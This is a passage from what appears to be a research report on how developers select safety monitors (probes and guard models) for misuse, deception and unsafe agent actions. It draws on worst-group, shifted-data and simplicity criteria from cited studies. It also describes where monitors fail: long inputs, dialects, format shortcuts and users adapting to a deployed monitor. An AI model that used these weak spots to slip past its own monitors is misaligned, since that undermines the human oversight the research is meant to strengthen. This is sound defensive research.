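Group methods can't help much with a group that is absent from the data. Three of Yang and colleagues' datasets test models on attributes missing from training, such as new backgrounds or new kinds of animal. On these datasets, none of the training methods consistently improved on ordinary training. On Living17, which tests new kinds of animal, worst-class selection came within 1.6 points of the oracle, which picks the best available model, but the training methods' worst-group accuracies were only between 24% and 33%.

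The other limitation is precision. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the lowest precision for any class. For a monitor that would usually be the precision of its flags. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful:

| | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
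| Worst-class accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms in 100,000 requests | 4,995 | 100 |
| Precision | 2% | 44% |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy favours P, which most companies couldn't deploy. The rule treats a 5% error rate on harmless requests as no worse than a 5% error rate on attacks, though the first produces about a thousand times as many mistakes.

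The problem disappears if the developer first sets each candidate's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless examples. Every candidate is then 99% accurate on harmless examples, so its worst-class accuracy is its detection rate (the share of attacks it catches), unless that rate is above 99%. Choosing by worst-class accuracy is then the same as choosing by detection rate at 1% false positives, so the rule doesn't help a developer who already uses that metric.

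Worst-group selection can still add information at a fixed false-positive rate. The developer could limit false alarms for every harmless group, then choose the candidate with the highest detection rate on its worst harmful group. The AlphaEvolve search described in the previous section did something similar by minimising the highest of several weighted error rates. Kramár and colleagues didn't report a search that used average error instead, so we can't tell how much this choice helped.

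### Which groups should a monitor have?

Length is an obvious attribute to group inputs by, since some of the Google DeepMind probes missed most attacks in long inputs. Inputs could also be grouped by wording. *HaloGuard 1.0* separates harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones from other harmless prompts, a distinction that is useful for selecting monitors as well as training them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If such prompts were 1% of harmless traffic, they would add at most 0.42 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so the problem would be easy to miss in the average.

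The toxicity classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), trained on CivilComments, correctly classified only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments in the identity group labelled "black", its worst group.

Language affects both false alarms and misses. At a single threshold, *HaloGuard 1.0* has more false alarms in every other language group than in English. The larger version's F1 is 97.3 in English and at most 91.6 in any other group. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a multilingual toxicity classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of harmless test cases, depending on the language, and missed between 19% and 54% of implicit hate speech. Using one threshold for all languages gives some languages more false alarms and others more misses, so part of a low worst-group score may reflect a badly placed threshold. A separate threshold for each language could fix that part without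 changing the monitor.

The same study's results for three guard models reveal a weakness of taking a minimum. Their balanced accuracies across languages were:

| Guard model | Worst language | Best language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 0.54 | 0.87 |

All three monitors are close to guessing in their worst language, so worst-group selection would rate them about equal and ignore every other language. One alternative is to measure how far each monitor falls short of the best monitor in each group, and to choose the monitor whose largest shortfall is smallest. A group on which every monitor fails would then no longer decide the result.

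The worst group can also differ from monitor to monitor. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five English dialects. One safety filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead had a detection rate for toxic prompts that was 3 to 5 percentage points lower in African American and Jamaican English, and a check for false alarms alone would not have revealed this.

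Kim and colleagues then retrained the first filter with 12 groups, one for each combination of six English varieties and two labels. Showing it equal numbers of examples from every group removed the dialect gap. Most of the gain came from this balance rather than from training for the worst group. They tested training methods, not selection rules, but a developer can balance a validation set in the same way. With equal groups, choosing by the average in the first table above would have been enough to pick B. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on group-balanced data rises with worst-group accuracy. But balance doesn't always help, and giving datasets equal weight in training slightly lowered the accuracy of Fomin's probes on left-out datasets.

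Source is harder to use as a grouping attribute in misuse data. Many of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so they provide no harmless prompts from a malicious source or malicious prompts from a harmless source. Testing whether a probe has learned the source requires those groups.

For deception probes, the natural groups are kinds of deception. A developer could use the 16 types from Natarajan and colleagues, who didn't test worst-group selection. Worst-group selection might be unreliable because it relies on datasets where probes do badly, and their probe rankings were least stable on a dataset where every probe did badly.

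### Fifty examples per group

A minimum over many small groups is a noisy score. Suppose that a monitor is 90% accurate on each of 10 groups, and that the validation set has 50 examples per group. The standard error of each group's score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 4.2 percentage points

Some group will score low by chance, so the lowest of the 10 scores averages about 83%. The monitor appears to have a weak group, though it has none.

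A second monitor is 92% accurate on nine groups and 80% on the tenth, so the first, at 90% on every group, is 10 points better on the worst group. If the developer scores each monitor on its own sample, chooses by worst-group accuracy and breaks ties at random, they will still pick the second about 28% of the time. Choosing by average accuracy would be worse. They would then pick the second about two times in three, because its true average is higher (90.8% against 90%). With 500 examples per group, a developer choosing by worst-group accuracy would almost never pick the second.

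Checking a limit on false alarms requires larger groups. A monitor that wrongly flags 4% of a harmless group has a 13% chance of flagging none of 50 examples from it. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, a developer needs about 1,600 harmless examples in each group. Harmless examples are usually easy to collect, but examples of a rare attack type may not be.

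Experiments on images also show that the number of examples matters, but their results differ on how many are enough. Liu and colleagues shrank the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images and still reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group. With half as many images, accuracy fell to 76.0%. Small sets can be enough when the candidates differ by tens of points, as they do on Waterbirds. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used validation sets with the same strong shortcuts as their training data, so the sets had very few examples in which the shortcut failed. They found that this scarcity made model selection and tuning unreliable. They argue that methods in earlier studies looked more practical because they were validated on sets with plenty of minority examples.

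Ten languages, five topics and two labels make 100 groups. At 50 examples per group, a test needs 5,000 examples. Evaluators with fewer examples can combine groups by checking languages and topics separately. Splitting each by label gives 30 larger groups, but this can miss failures that occur only on one topic in one language.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Developers who use a language model to write their validation examples can specify the topic, language and length of each one, so they get those group labels with almost no extra work. For real traffic, or for shortcuts that nobody has thought of, they would have to infer the groups.

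In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) clustered images by visual style, using statistics of a network's activations, and treated each combination of cluster and class as a group. They chose settings by performance on the worst of these inferred groups. They also point out that some earlier methods described as needing no group labels had reused settings that Sagawa and colleagues tuned with true group labels.

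Another approach uses a model's mistakes. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) describes two classifiers, each trained on a random half of the training data. Each learns to copy the other's confident mistakes on the half the other hasn't seen, which pushes both towards the shortcut. The method then uses their errors to divide the training and validation examples into groups. It also tunes the two classifiers without group labels, by counting the copied mistakes.

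Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, tested inferred groups directly as a selection rule. Their method finds recurring visual elements, such as water or trees, and trains a classifier on a more even mixture of them. They stopped training by three different rules and reported the worst-group accuracy of each:

| Dataset | Human-labelled groups | Inferred groups | Average accuracy |
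|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 88.0% | 89.2% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Coloured digits | 79.0% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Selecting by inferred groups beat selecting by average accuracy by 8 points on CelebA and did slightly worse on the other two datasets, though those differences are within the error bars. Arefin and colleagues' training method had already reduced the reliance on shortcuts, so selection may have had less left to improve. They also didn't compare against worst-class accuracy. Each inferred group belongs to a single class, so part of the gain on CelebA may again come from correcting for class imbalance.

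Inferred groups have to capture the attribute that causes the failure. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that clusters images by the parts that influenced a model's decision, and it worked poorly when features were complex or the smallest groups were tiny. All four of these studies used images. For a text monitor, clustering might separate prompts by topic or source but miss the difference between a lie and a role-play, the distinction a deception probe most needs to get right.

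## Would validating on shifted data find better monitors?

Validating on shifted data can reject very fragile models if the validation data weaken the same shortcut that fails after deployment. For other shifts, experiments on images and medical records found little gain over ordinary held-out data, and sometimes a loss. There is less evidence on monitors. In the closest comparison, the candidate with the best ordinary held-out score also did best on left-out sources.

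### Three rules on seven image datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three selection rules with a test suite called DomainBed. Each of its seven datasets consists of several domains, which are sets of images that show the same categories but differ in origin or style, such as photos, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one domain for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random combinations of settings each time and chose among them in three ways:

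- Pooled validation: set aside 20% of each training domain, combine these images, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is ordinary held-out selection.
- Leave-one-domain-out: for each combination of settings, train one model without each training domain and score it on the domain it missed. Choose the settings with the highest average, then retrain on all the training domains.
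- Oracle selection: choose with labelled images from the hidden domain. The researchers allowed one check per combination of settings, at the end of training, so that this rule couldn't also decide when to stop.

Pooled validation assumes that future data will resemble the training data, while leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the future domain will differ from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.

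The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for models with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST (rotated digits) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS (artistic styles) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
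| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Leave-one-domain-out never beat pooled validation here. It trailed by 3.2 points, or by 0.8 points without Colored MNIST. The other eight training methods show a similar pattern. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that pooled validation is the right rule, since oracle selection did about 2 points better.

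### Why leaving out a domain backfired

Colored MNIST contains a strong shortcut. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and the shape of a digit indicates the right class 75% of the time. Colour indicates it 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third, where the link is reversed. The results for each hidden domain differ greatly:

| Hidden domain (how often colour is right) | Training method | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
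|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ordinary | 72.7% | 46.0% | 72.3% |
| 80% | Ordinary | 73.2% | 46.6% | 73.1% |
| 10% | Ordinary | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 10% | Invariant risk minimization | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |

Suppose the hidden domain is the one where colour is right 90% of the time. Colour points to opposite labels in the other two domains, so a model trained on both learns to use shape and scores close to 75%. Leave-one-domain-out validation never tests such a model, because it trains on one domain at a time, and within either domain colour is a better guide than shape. A model trained where colour is right 80% of the time scores about 10% on the reversed domain, and a model trained on the reversed domain scores about 20% on the other. Settings that produce well-trained models therefore average 15%, while settings that produce models that have learned almost nothing score about 50%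 by guessing. The rule picks the second kind, and retraining with those settings on both domains gives another model that is close to guessing.

If the reversed domain is hidden, leave-one-domain-out validation fails for another reason, which is that both training domains contain the same shortcut. Colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so a model that relies on colour averages 85% on the domains left out, while one that relies on shape averages 75%.

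The last row of the table shows how much a selection rule can matter. Invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to find features for which the same classifier is best in every domain, produced a model with 65.2% accuracy on the reversed domain. Pooled validation instead chose one with 10.1%, a selection regret of 55 points.

These results don't rule out choosing monitors by their scores on left-out datasets. Removing one of 17 training datasets loses much less than removing one of two. The problem can still occur if one dataset contains the only counterexamples to a shortcut. For instance, if a single dataset supplies all the harmless tool calls, every candidate trained without it may learn to treat tool calls as attacks. The score on that dataset then reflects a mistake that the final monitor, trained on all the datasets, might not make. It is a warning sign if every candidate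 scores near or below chance on a left-out dataset.

### Validating on a separate source

A developer can also reserve one source for validation only. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tried this on intensive-care records. They trained models on patients from three regions of the United States to predict deaths in hospital, validated them on patients from hospitals with no recorded region, and tested them on patients from the South.

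To create a shortcut, the researchers added a column that copied the true outcome but was sometimes wrong. It was right for half of the patients in the validation hospitals, which made it useless there, and for only 10% in the South. They varied how often it was right in the training hospitals. The results for ordinary training were:

| Added column in training hospitals | AUROC in the South, pooled validation | AUROC in the South, separate source |
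|---|---|---|
| Right for 90% on average | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| Right for 70% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Right for 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| No added column | 0.879 | 0.871 |

Validating on the separate source helped greatly when the shortcut was strong and made almost no difference otherwise. Even when it was strong, the chosen model was far worse than one trained without the added column, so the rule seems to have picked the best of a set of poor models.

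The researchers point out that this gain was to be expected, because they deliberately placed the validation hospitals halfway between the training and test hospitals. A developer who knew the shortcut well enough to do the same could also try to remove it from the training data.

The gain disappeared on real chest X-rays with no added shortcut. Models trained on two American datasets and chosen on a third had an AUROC of 0.845 on data from a hospital outside the United States, while those chosen by pooled validation scored 0.862. When the models detected only pneumonia, the figures were 0.697 and 0.718 respectively. The pneumonia gap is well within the variation between repeated runs, but neither result supports using one unfamiliar hospital as a stand-in for another.

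Choosing models by their worst score across several domains was no more reliable. In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) tested this rule on two kinds of time series, electricity demand and emotions in recorded conversations. They chose models by either their average performance across domains or their performance on the worst one, then measured each chosen model on its worst domain in the test data. Choosing by the worst domain gave the better result in only 4 of 10 comparisons.

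Small domains may be one reason. The conversation data had 11 domains, and the one for rare changes of emotion had 19 validation examples. An accuracy of 58% measured on 19 examples would have a standard error of 11 points, while the training methods' results differed by at most 4 points.

### Leave-one-dataset-out as a rule for monitors

Researchers have mostly used leave-one-dataset-out to measure how far monitors' scores fall on unfamiliar sources, as Fomin did for misuse probes. To choose a monitor with it, a developer would:

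1. List the sources of training data, and treat datasets that share prompts or creators as one source.
2. Train every candidate recipe (a design, layer and settings) once without each source. Fit thresholds and any rescaling on the remaining sources only.
3. Score each resulting monitor on the source it missed.
4. Combine each recipe's scores, by taking either the mean or the lowest.
5. Retrain the best recipe on all the sources.

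This procedure chooses a training recipe rather than a particular trained monitor. It can't choose between random seeds, because the developer doesn't deploy any of the copies it scored.

Datasets with only one label are a serious obstacle to validating on shifted data. They make up 22 of the 29 that David and colleagues used, and AUROC is undefined on them. Accuracy is defined, but a monitor that flags everything scores 100% on every malicious dataset. A developer could instead set each monitor's threshold on harmless prompts from the remaining sources, then report the detection rate on malicious datasets and the false-positive rate on harmless ones. Leaving out a malicious and a harmless dataset together also works if their formats match, as with injections in emails and ordinary emails. Otherwise, a monitor may separate them by format alone.

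Some scores, such as F1, also depend on the share of harmful examples in the dataset. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of software that recognises facial movements, reports one movement that is present in 66.3% of one dataset and 7.0% of another. If the share of harmful examples varied as much, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of 0.93 at the higher share and 0.70 at the lower. Judging monitors by their lowest F1 would therefore tend to mean judging them on the dataset with the smallest share of harmful examples. Detection and false-positive rates don't have this problem.

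A mean across sources can be noisy even if every source is large. David and colleagues found that scores on left-out datasets varied mainly with the choice of dataset. Variation that affects all candidates equally cancels out when they are compared on the same sources, but differences in which sources each candidate does well on do not. If the gap between two candidates has a standard deviation of 15 points across 17 sources, its mean has a standard error of 3.6 points. Reducing that error would take more sources, since adding prompts to the existing ones would barely help.

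### Nested splits and training runs

The winner's curse makes the winning recipe's left-out score too optimistic. Avoiding this bias requires a nested split. The developer sets one source aside, runs the whole selection procedure on the others, retrains the winner on them and scores it once on the source set aside. The developer repeats this for every source and averages the scores to estimate how well the procedure works on a new source. Different rounds may choose different recipes, so the estimate applies to the procedure, not to any one monitor.

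*Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025) uses this design in another field, with 27 datasets. In each round it sets one dataset aside and chooses settings by leaving out each of the other 26 in turn. It fits its rescaling only on the datasets in use, so no information leaks from the one set aside.

With C recipes and K sources, the number of training runs is:

| Procedure | Training runs | 20 recipes, 17 sources |
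|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | C | 20 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | CK + 1 | 341 |
| With a nested estimate | C(K + K(K − 1)/2) + 1 | 3,061 |

The nested estimate needs only one run per recipe for each pair of sources. For example, the same monitor trained without sources 3 and 8 can be scored on source 8 when source 3 is set aside, and on source 3 when source 8 is set aside.

The computation is manageable for probes, since a developer can save the activations once and fit every probe on them. Fine-tuned guard models need much more. Jiao and Anderson (2026, *Agent Safety from Within*) took 2.11 hours to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter guard model. At that speed, 341 runs one after another would take 30 days. Combining the 17 sources into five groups would reduce that to 101 runs and about 9 days, but each run would then omit a fifth of the sources, which makes the problem seen on Colored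 MNIST more likely.

### A small comparison on agent monitors

Jiao and Anderson trained monitors to detect unsafe behaviour in records of agents using tools. They used six benchmarks and two language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. One design was a plain probe, another averaged several probes, and a third combined the most useful activations from many layers. They tested each design on held-out records from all six benchmarks, then on each benchmark after training on the other five. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe records.

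| Model and design | Held-out | Mean on left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen, several probes | 85.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen, many layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama, plain probe | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama, several probes | 85.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama, many layers | 85.4 | 63.5 |

All six scores fall by about 20 points on the left-out datasets, but the ranking changes little. The rank correlation between held-out score and left-out mean is about 0.8. The same design ranks first on both, so selecting by leave-one-dataset-out validation would have led to the same choice with far more work.

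Held-out scores did mislead in narrower comparisons. A developer using them to choose a language model for the plain probe would have picked Llama, which scored 0.9 points higher than Qwen on held-out data but 4.3 points lower on left-out benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, the many-layer design on Qwen beat the plain probe by 11.8 points when the training data included other AgentDojo records, but trailed it by 2.6 points when the training data included none.

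### Four candidates and three winners

The choice between the mean and the lowest score can matter as much as the choice to leave sources out. Take four invented recipes and four sources, with balanced accuracy as the score:

| Recipe | Pooled validation | Chat left out | Email left out | Documents left out | Tool use left out | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **98.9%** | 90% | 84% | 78% | 52% | 76% | 52% |
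| B | 98.4% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 60% | **85%** | 60% |
| C | 97.6% | 84% | 82% | 82% | 76% | 81% | **76%** |
| D | 96.9% | 80% | 78% | 72% | 70% | 75% | 70% |

Monitor A has the best pooled validation score, B has the best mean score on left-out sources, and C has the best score on its worst left-out source. B beats A on every left-out source, so A is a poor choice unless future traffic closely resembles the training data, and even then A is only half a point better. For the same reason, there is no case for choosing D over C.

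The choice between B and C depends on what the monitor will face. Let q be the share of unfamiliar traffic that resembles the tool-use source, and suppose the other three sources share the rest equally. The expected accuracies, in percent, are

B: 93.3 − 33.3q
C: 82.7 − 6.7q

The two are equal at q = 0.4, so B is better if less than 40% of the unfamiliar traffic resembles tool use. The mean weights every source equally, which is equivalent to a tool-use share of 25%. The worst score uses only each recipe's worst source, which is tool use for all four.

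Choosing by the worst score is also sensitive to which datasets the developer collected. Without the tool-use source, B would win on both the mean and the worst score. If many of that source's labels were wrong, C might win only because of those errors. A developer should check the labels of any source that decides the result, and rank the monitors again without that source.

### Does one shift stand in for another?

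The selection formula given earlier also applies to shifted validation data, but ρ is now the correlation between candidates' scores on the shifted data and their scores on deployment traffic. A shifted validation set is better than a familiar one only if its ρ is higher.

Validating on shifted data is likely to find better monitors when the validation shift and the deployment shift weaken the same shortcut, as in the hospital records with the added column. If they weaken different shortcuts, performance under one shift may be unrelated or inversely related to performance under the other. David and colleagues tested two kinds of typing errors, and the averaging network did better than the single-token probe on one kind but worse on the other, so validating on one kind could have led to the wrong choice for the other. Similarly, labelled examples helped in choosing activation components for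 deception probes because the examples came from the target itself.

Jiao and Anderson give a reason to expect such failures in agent monitoring. They compared harmful content, which is visible in a request or action, with unsafe tool use, where an action is wrong only in context, such as a payment the user hadn't authorised. Inside the language models they studied, the directions that best separated safe from unsafe examples were nearly at right angles for the two kinds of harm, and a direction learned from one kind was less accurate at ranking examples of the other. A validation set containing only harmful requests could therefore be a poor guide to which monitor best detects unauthorised payments.

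Varied validation data prot
ects against more of these failures than one large shifted dataset does. Google DeepMind's mildly shifted validation set, for example, contained no long inputs, so it couldn't show which designs failed on them.

### When users adapt to the chosen monitor

Deploying a monitor changes the traffic it receives. Some users whose requests get through will repeat what worked, while those whose requests are blocked will try something else or give up. As a result, the attacks that the monitor misses make up a growing share of all attacks.

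Suppose one monitor misses 5% of the attacks in a validation set and another misses 8%. If users adapt until half of all attacks are of kinds that the deployed monitor misses, either monitor would catch only half. The 3-point difference then matters less than how hard the misses are to find and how quickly the developer can retrain. A fixed validation set measures neither, but testers could measure how hard the misses are to find by spending equal effort attacking each shortlisted monitor.

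Data from deployment can also bias the choice of the next monitor. If staff label only flagged conversations, the data leave out every attack that the current monitor missed. Its detection rate and false-positive rate on those data are both 100%, because it flagged every conversation in them. A random sample of all traffic avoids this bias but contains few attacks. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, labelling 10,000 of them yields about 10 harmful ones.

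### Choosing without labels from the new data

Some selection rules need no labels from the target data. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, use only the training domains. They add a second term to the validation loss, which measures how differently a model represents images from different domains:

0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × difference between domains

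Across 12 training methods, this rule raised average accuracy by about 0.5 points on VLCS and lowered it by 0.4 on PACS, compared with pooled validation. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, the best result rose from 10.5% to 15.6%, still far below chance. For misuse probes, information about a prompt's source overlaps with information about whether it is malicious, so penalising differences between sources could favour monitors that detect less.

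Other methods use unlabelled examples of the new data to predict each model's accuracy. One of them, average thresholded confidence, finds the confidence level t that satisfies

share of familiar examples with confidence above t = accuracy on familiar examples

and then predicts that accuracy on the new data will equal the share of new examples with confidence above t. Agreement methods, as described earlier, compare the answers of pairs of models.

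*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifts. It reports the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, the measure that matters for selection. Earlier studies had often compared only models with the same architecture, where most correlations were above 0.95. *ODP-Bench* mixes architectures, as many candidate pools for monitors do. The table gives results for three of the stronger methods. The third compares the labels a model predicts on new data with the true labels in familiar data.

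| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Label comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial image damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

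The methods worked well for damaged or newly collected images and poorly for groups in which a strong shortcut fails. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently label blond men as not blond, and a confidence-based method will count those errors as probably correct.

The negative correlations for label comparison may have a simpler explanation. Each of these worst groups contains only one true label, so a model that classified the whole group correctly would predict only that label, which is very different from the mix of labels in the familiar data. The same problem would affect misuse monitors if attacks became much more or less common.

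Single-label groups don't explain the other failures, though. Five methods that can handle a single label had an average correlation of about 0.73 when applied to one PACS category at a time, where there was no strong shortcut. The same methods averaged about 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. One method based on changes in average confidence had a correlation of 0.83 on Waterbirds but −0.75 on CheXpert, and a developer without labels could not tell which case applied.

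CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, is the closest of the 29 shifts to safety monitoring, and two methods ranked its 30 models well. But those methods predicted overall accuracy, and most of the comments are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, so ranking monitors by accuracy would put it above most useful ones, even if accuracy were predicted perfectly.

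## Do simpler monitors hold up better under shift?

Simpler monitors sometimes hold up better under shift, but there is little support for preferring them in general. Two studies allow a direct check because they tested monitors of different complexity on new data. Choosing the simplest of several nearly tied candidates made almost no difference on average in one study and lowered performance by about 4 points in the other.

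The proposal is a tie-breaker. Let s(m) be the held-out score of monitor m, c(m) its complexity and δ a tolerance. The developer deploys the monitor with the lowest c(m) among those for which

s(m) ≥ best held-out score − δ

A sensible tolerance is about the size of the measurement error. Suppose a developer scores two monitors on the same 2,000 examples, and exactly one monitor is right on 20 of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √20 / 2,000, or 0.22 percentage points, so a gap of 0.2 points is weak evidence that the higher-scoring monitor is better. With a much wider tolerance, the developer gives up accuracy on familiar data in the hope of gaining some on unfamiliar data.

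Complexity is harder to define than the tolerance, because "simple" can mean several things:

| Sense of "simple" | Simpler choice | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | A probe instead of a guard model | How many separate patterns the monitor can store |
| Stronger regularization | A larger penalty on weights | The size of the weights |
| Linear form | A weighted sum instead of a neural network | Rules such as "exactly one of A and B" |
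| Difference of means | The direction between two class averages instead of fitted weights | Adjustment to individual examples |
| Shorter description | Labels that take fewer bits to transmit | Patterns that take many examples to learn |
| Earlier layer | The first of several tied layers | How much processing the language model has done |

### Probes that can learn random labels

The usual argument for simple probes is that flexible ones can memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined

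selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network have almost the same held-out accuracy, but the linear probe is clearly more selective. The large network's mistakes suggest why selectivity might matter. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network had combined the final "s" with signs that the word was part of a name.

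The most selective probe wasn't always the most accurate. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. After tuning for selectivity, the network still scored higher, at 92.8% against 91.0%.

Two later papers question what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words such as "love" can be more than one part of speech, while the control task gives each word only one label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a language model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can identify words from the activations.

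A control task also tests only for the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that could score well by recognising an activation's position and predicting the usual outcome there. It shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, trains control probes on the shuffled labels, and subtracts their AUROC from the real probes' AUROC. The average difference was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so the real probes had learned more than position.

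Developers of misuse monitors could shuffle labels within each data source in the same way. In Fomin's data, a classifier given only the source would be right about 90% of the time, so a probe with 99% accuracy would have a selectivity of about 9 points. Shuffling within sources would test a monitor better than assigning random labels to words. But Hewitt and Liang scored their probes on text from the same collection as the training data, and nobody seems to have tested whether the most selective monitor in a pool does best on new sources.

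### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure simplicity by how many bits a sender who has both the activations and the labels needs to convey the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01.

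The receiver also needs the probe. In the version that is easier to run, sender and receiver both train it as they go. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block,

description length = t₁ log₂ K + cost of each later block under the probe trained on the earlier ones

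A probe that learns the task from few examples has a shorter description length than one that learns more slowly but eventually matches its accuracy. On ELMo's first layer, a neural network probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on randomly assigned tags. The description length was 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 bits for the random ones, about five times as long.

Description length and selectivity can rank candidates differently on simplicity. In one network, the first layer had the shorter description of the real labels (96,000 bits against 115,000 for the second), but the second layer had the higher selectivity (7.9 against 5.6). A developer who wanted to choose the simpler layer would first have to decide which measure to use.

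For a monitor, the more serious problem is that a shortcut can be quick to learn. If every office email in the training data is harmless, a probe may need only a few examples to associate that format with harmlessness, but thousands to recognise a concealed request for help with a crime. Choosing the monitor with the shortest description length would then favour the one that relied on the email format.

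### The difference between two averages

A difference-of-means probe involves no fitting beyond two averages. With μ₊ the average activation of harmful examples and μ₋ that of harmless ones,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋ and score = θ · x

where x is the activation being scored. If the training data consist of matched pairs, whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out in the subtraction.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, can also use numbers whose average is the same in both classes. Suppose a core feature averages 1.5y with variance 1, as in the earlier two-feature model. A second number averages zero in both classes, but its noise correlates at 0.8 with the core feature's noise. The best linear monitor subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the core feature, which removes much of the noise and raises accuracy from 93.3% to 99.4%. If that correlation disappears after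 deployment, the same monitor's accuracy falls to 87.9%. The difference-of-means probe gives the second number no weight, so its accuracy stays at 93.3%.

In that example, the held-out gap is too large to count as a tie. With a correlation of 0.3, the gap is less than a point. The simpler probe then scores 0.9 points higher if the correlation disappears and 2.5 points higher if it reverses.

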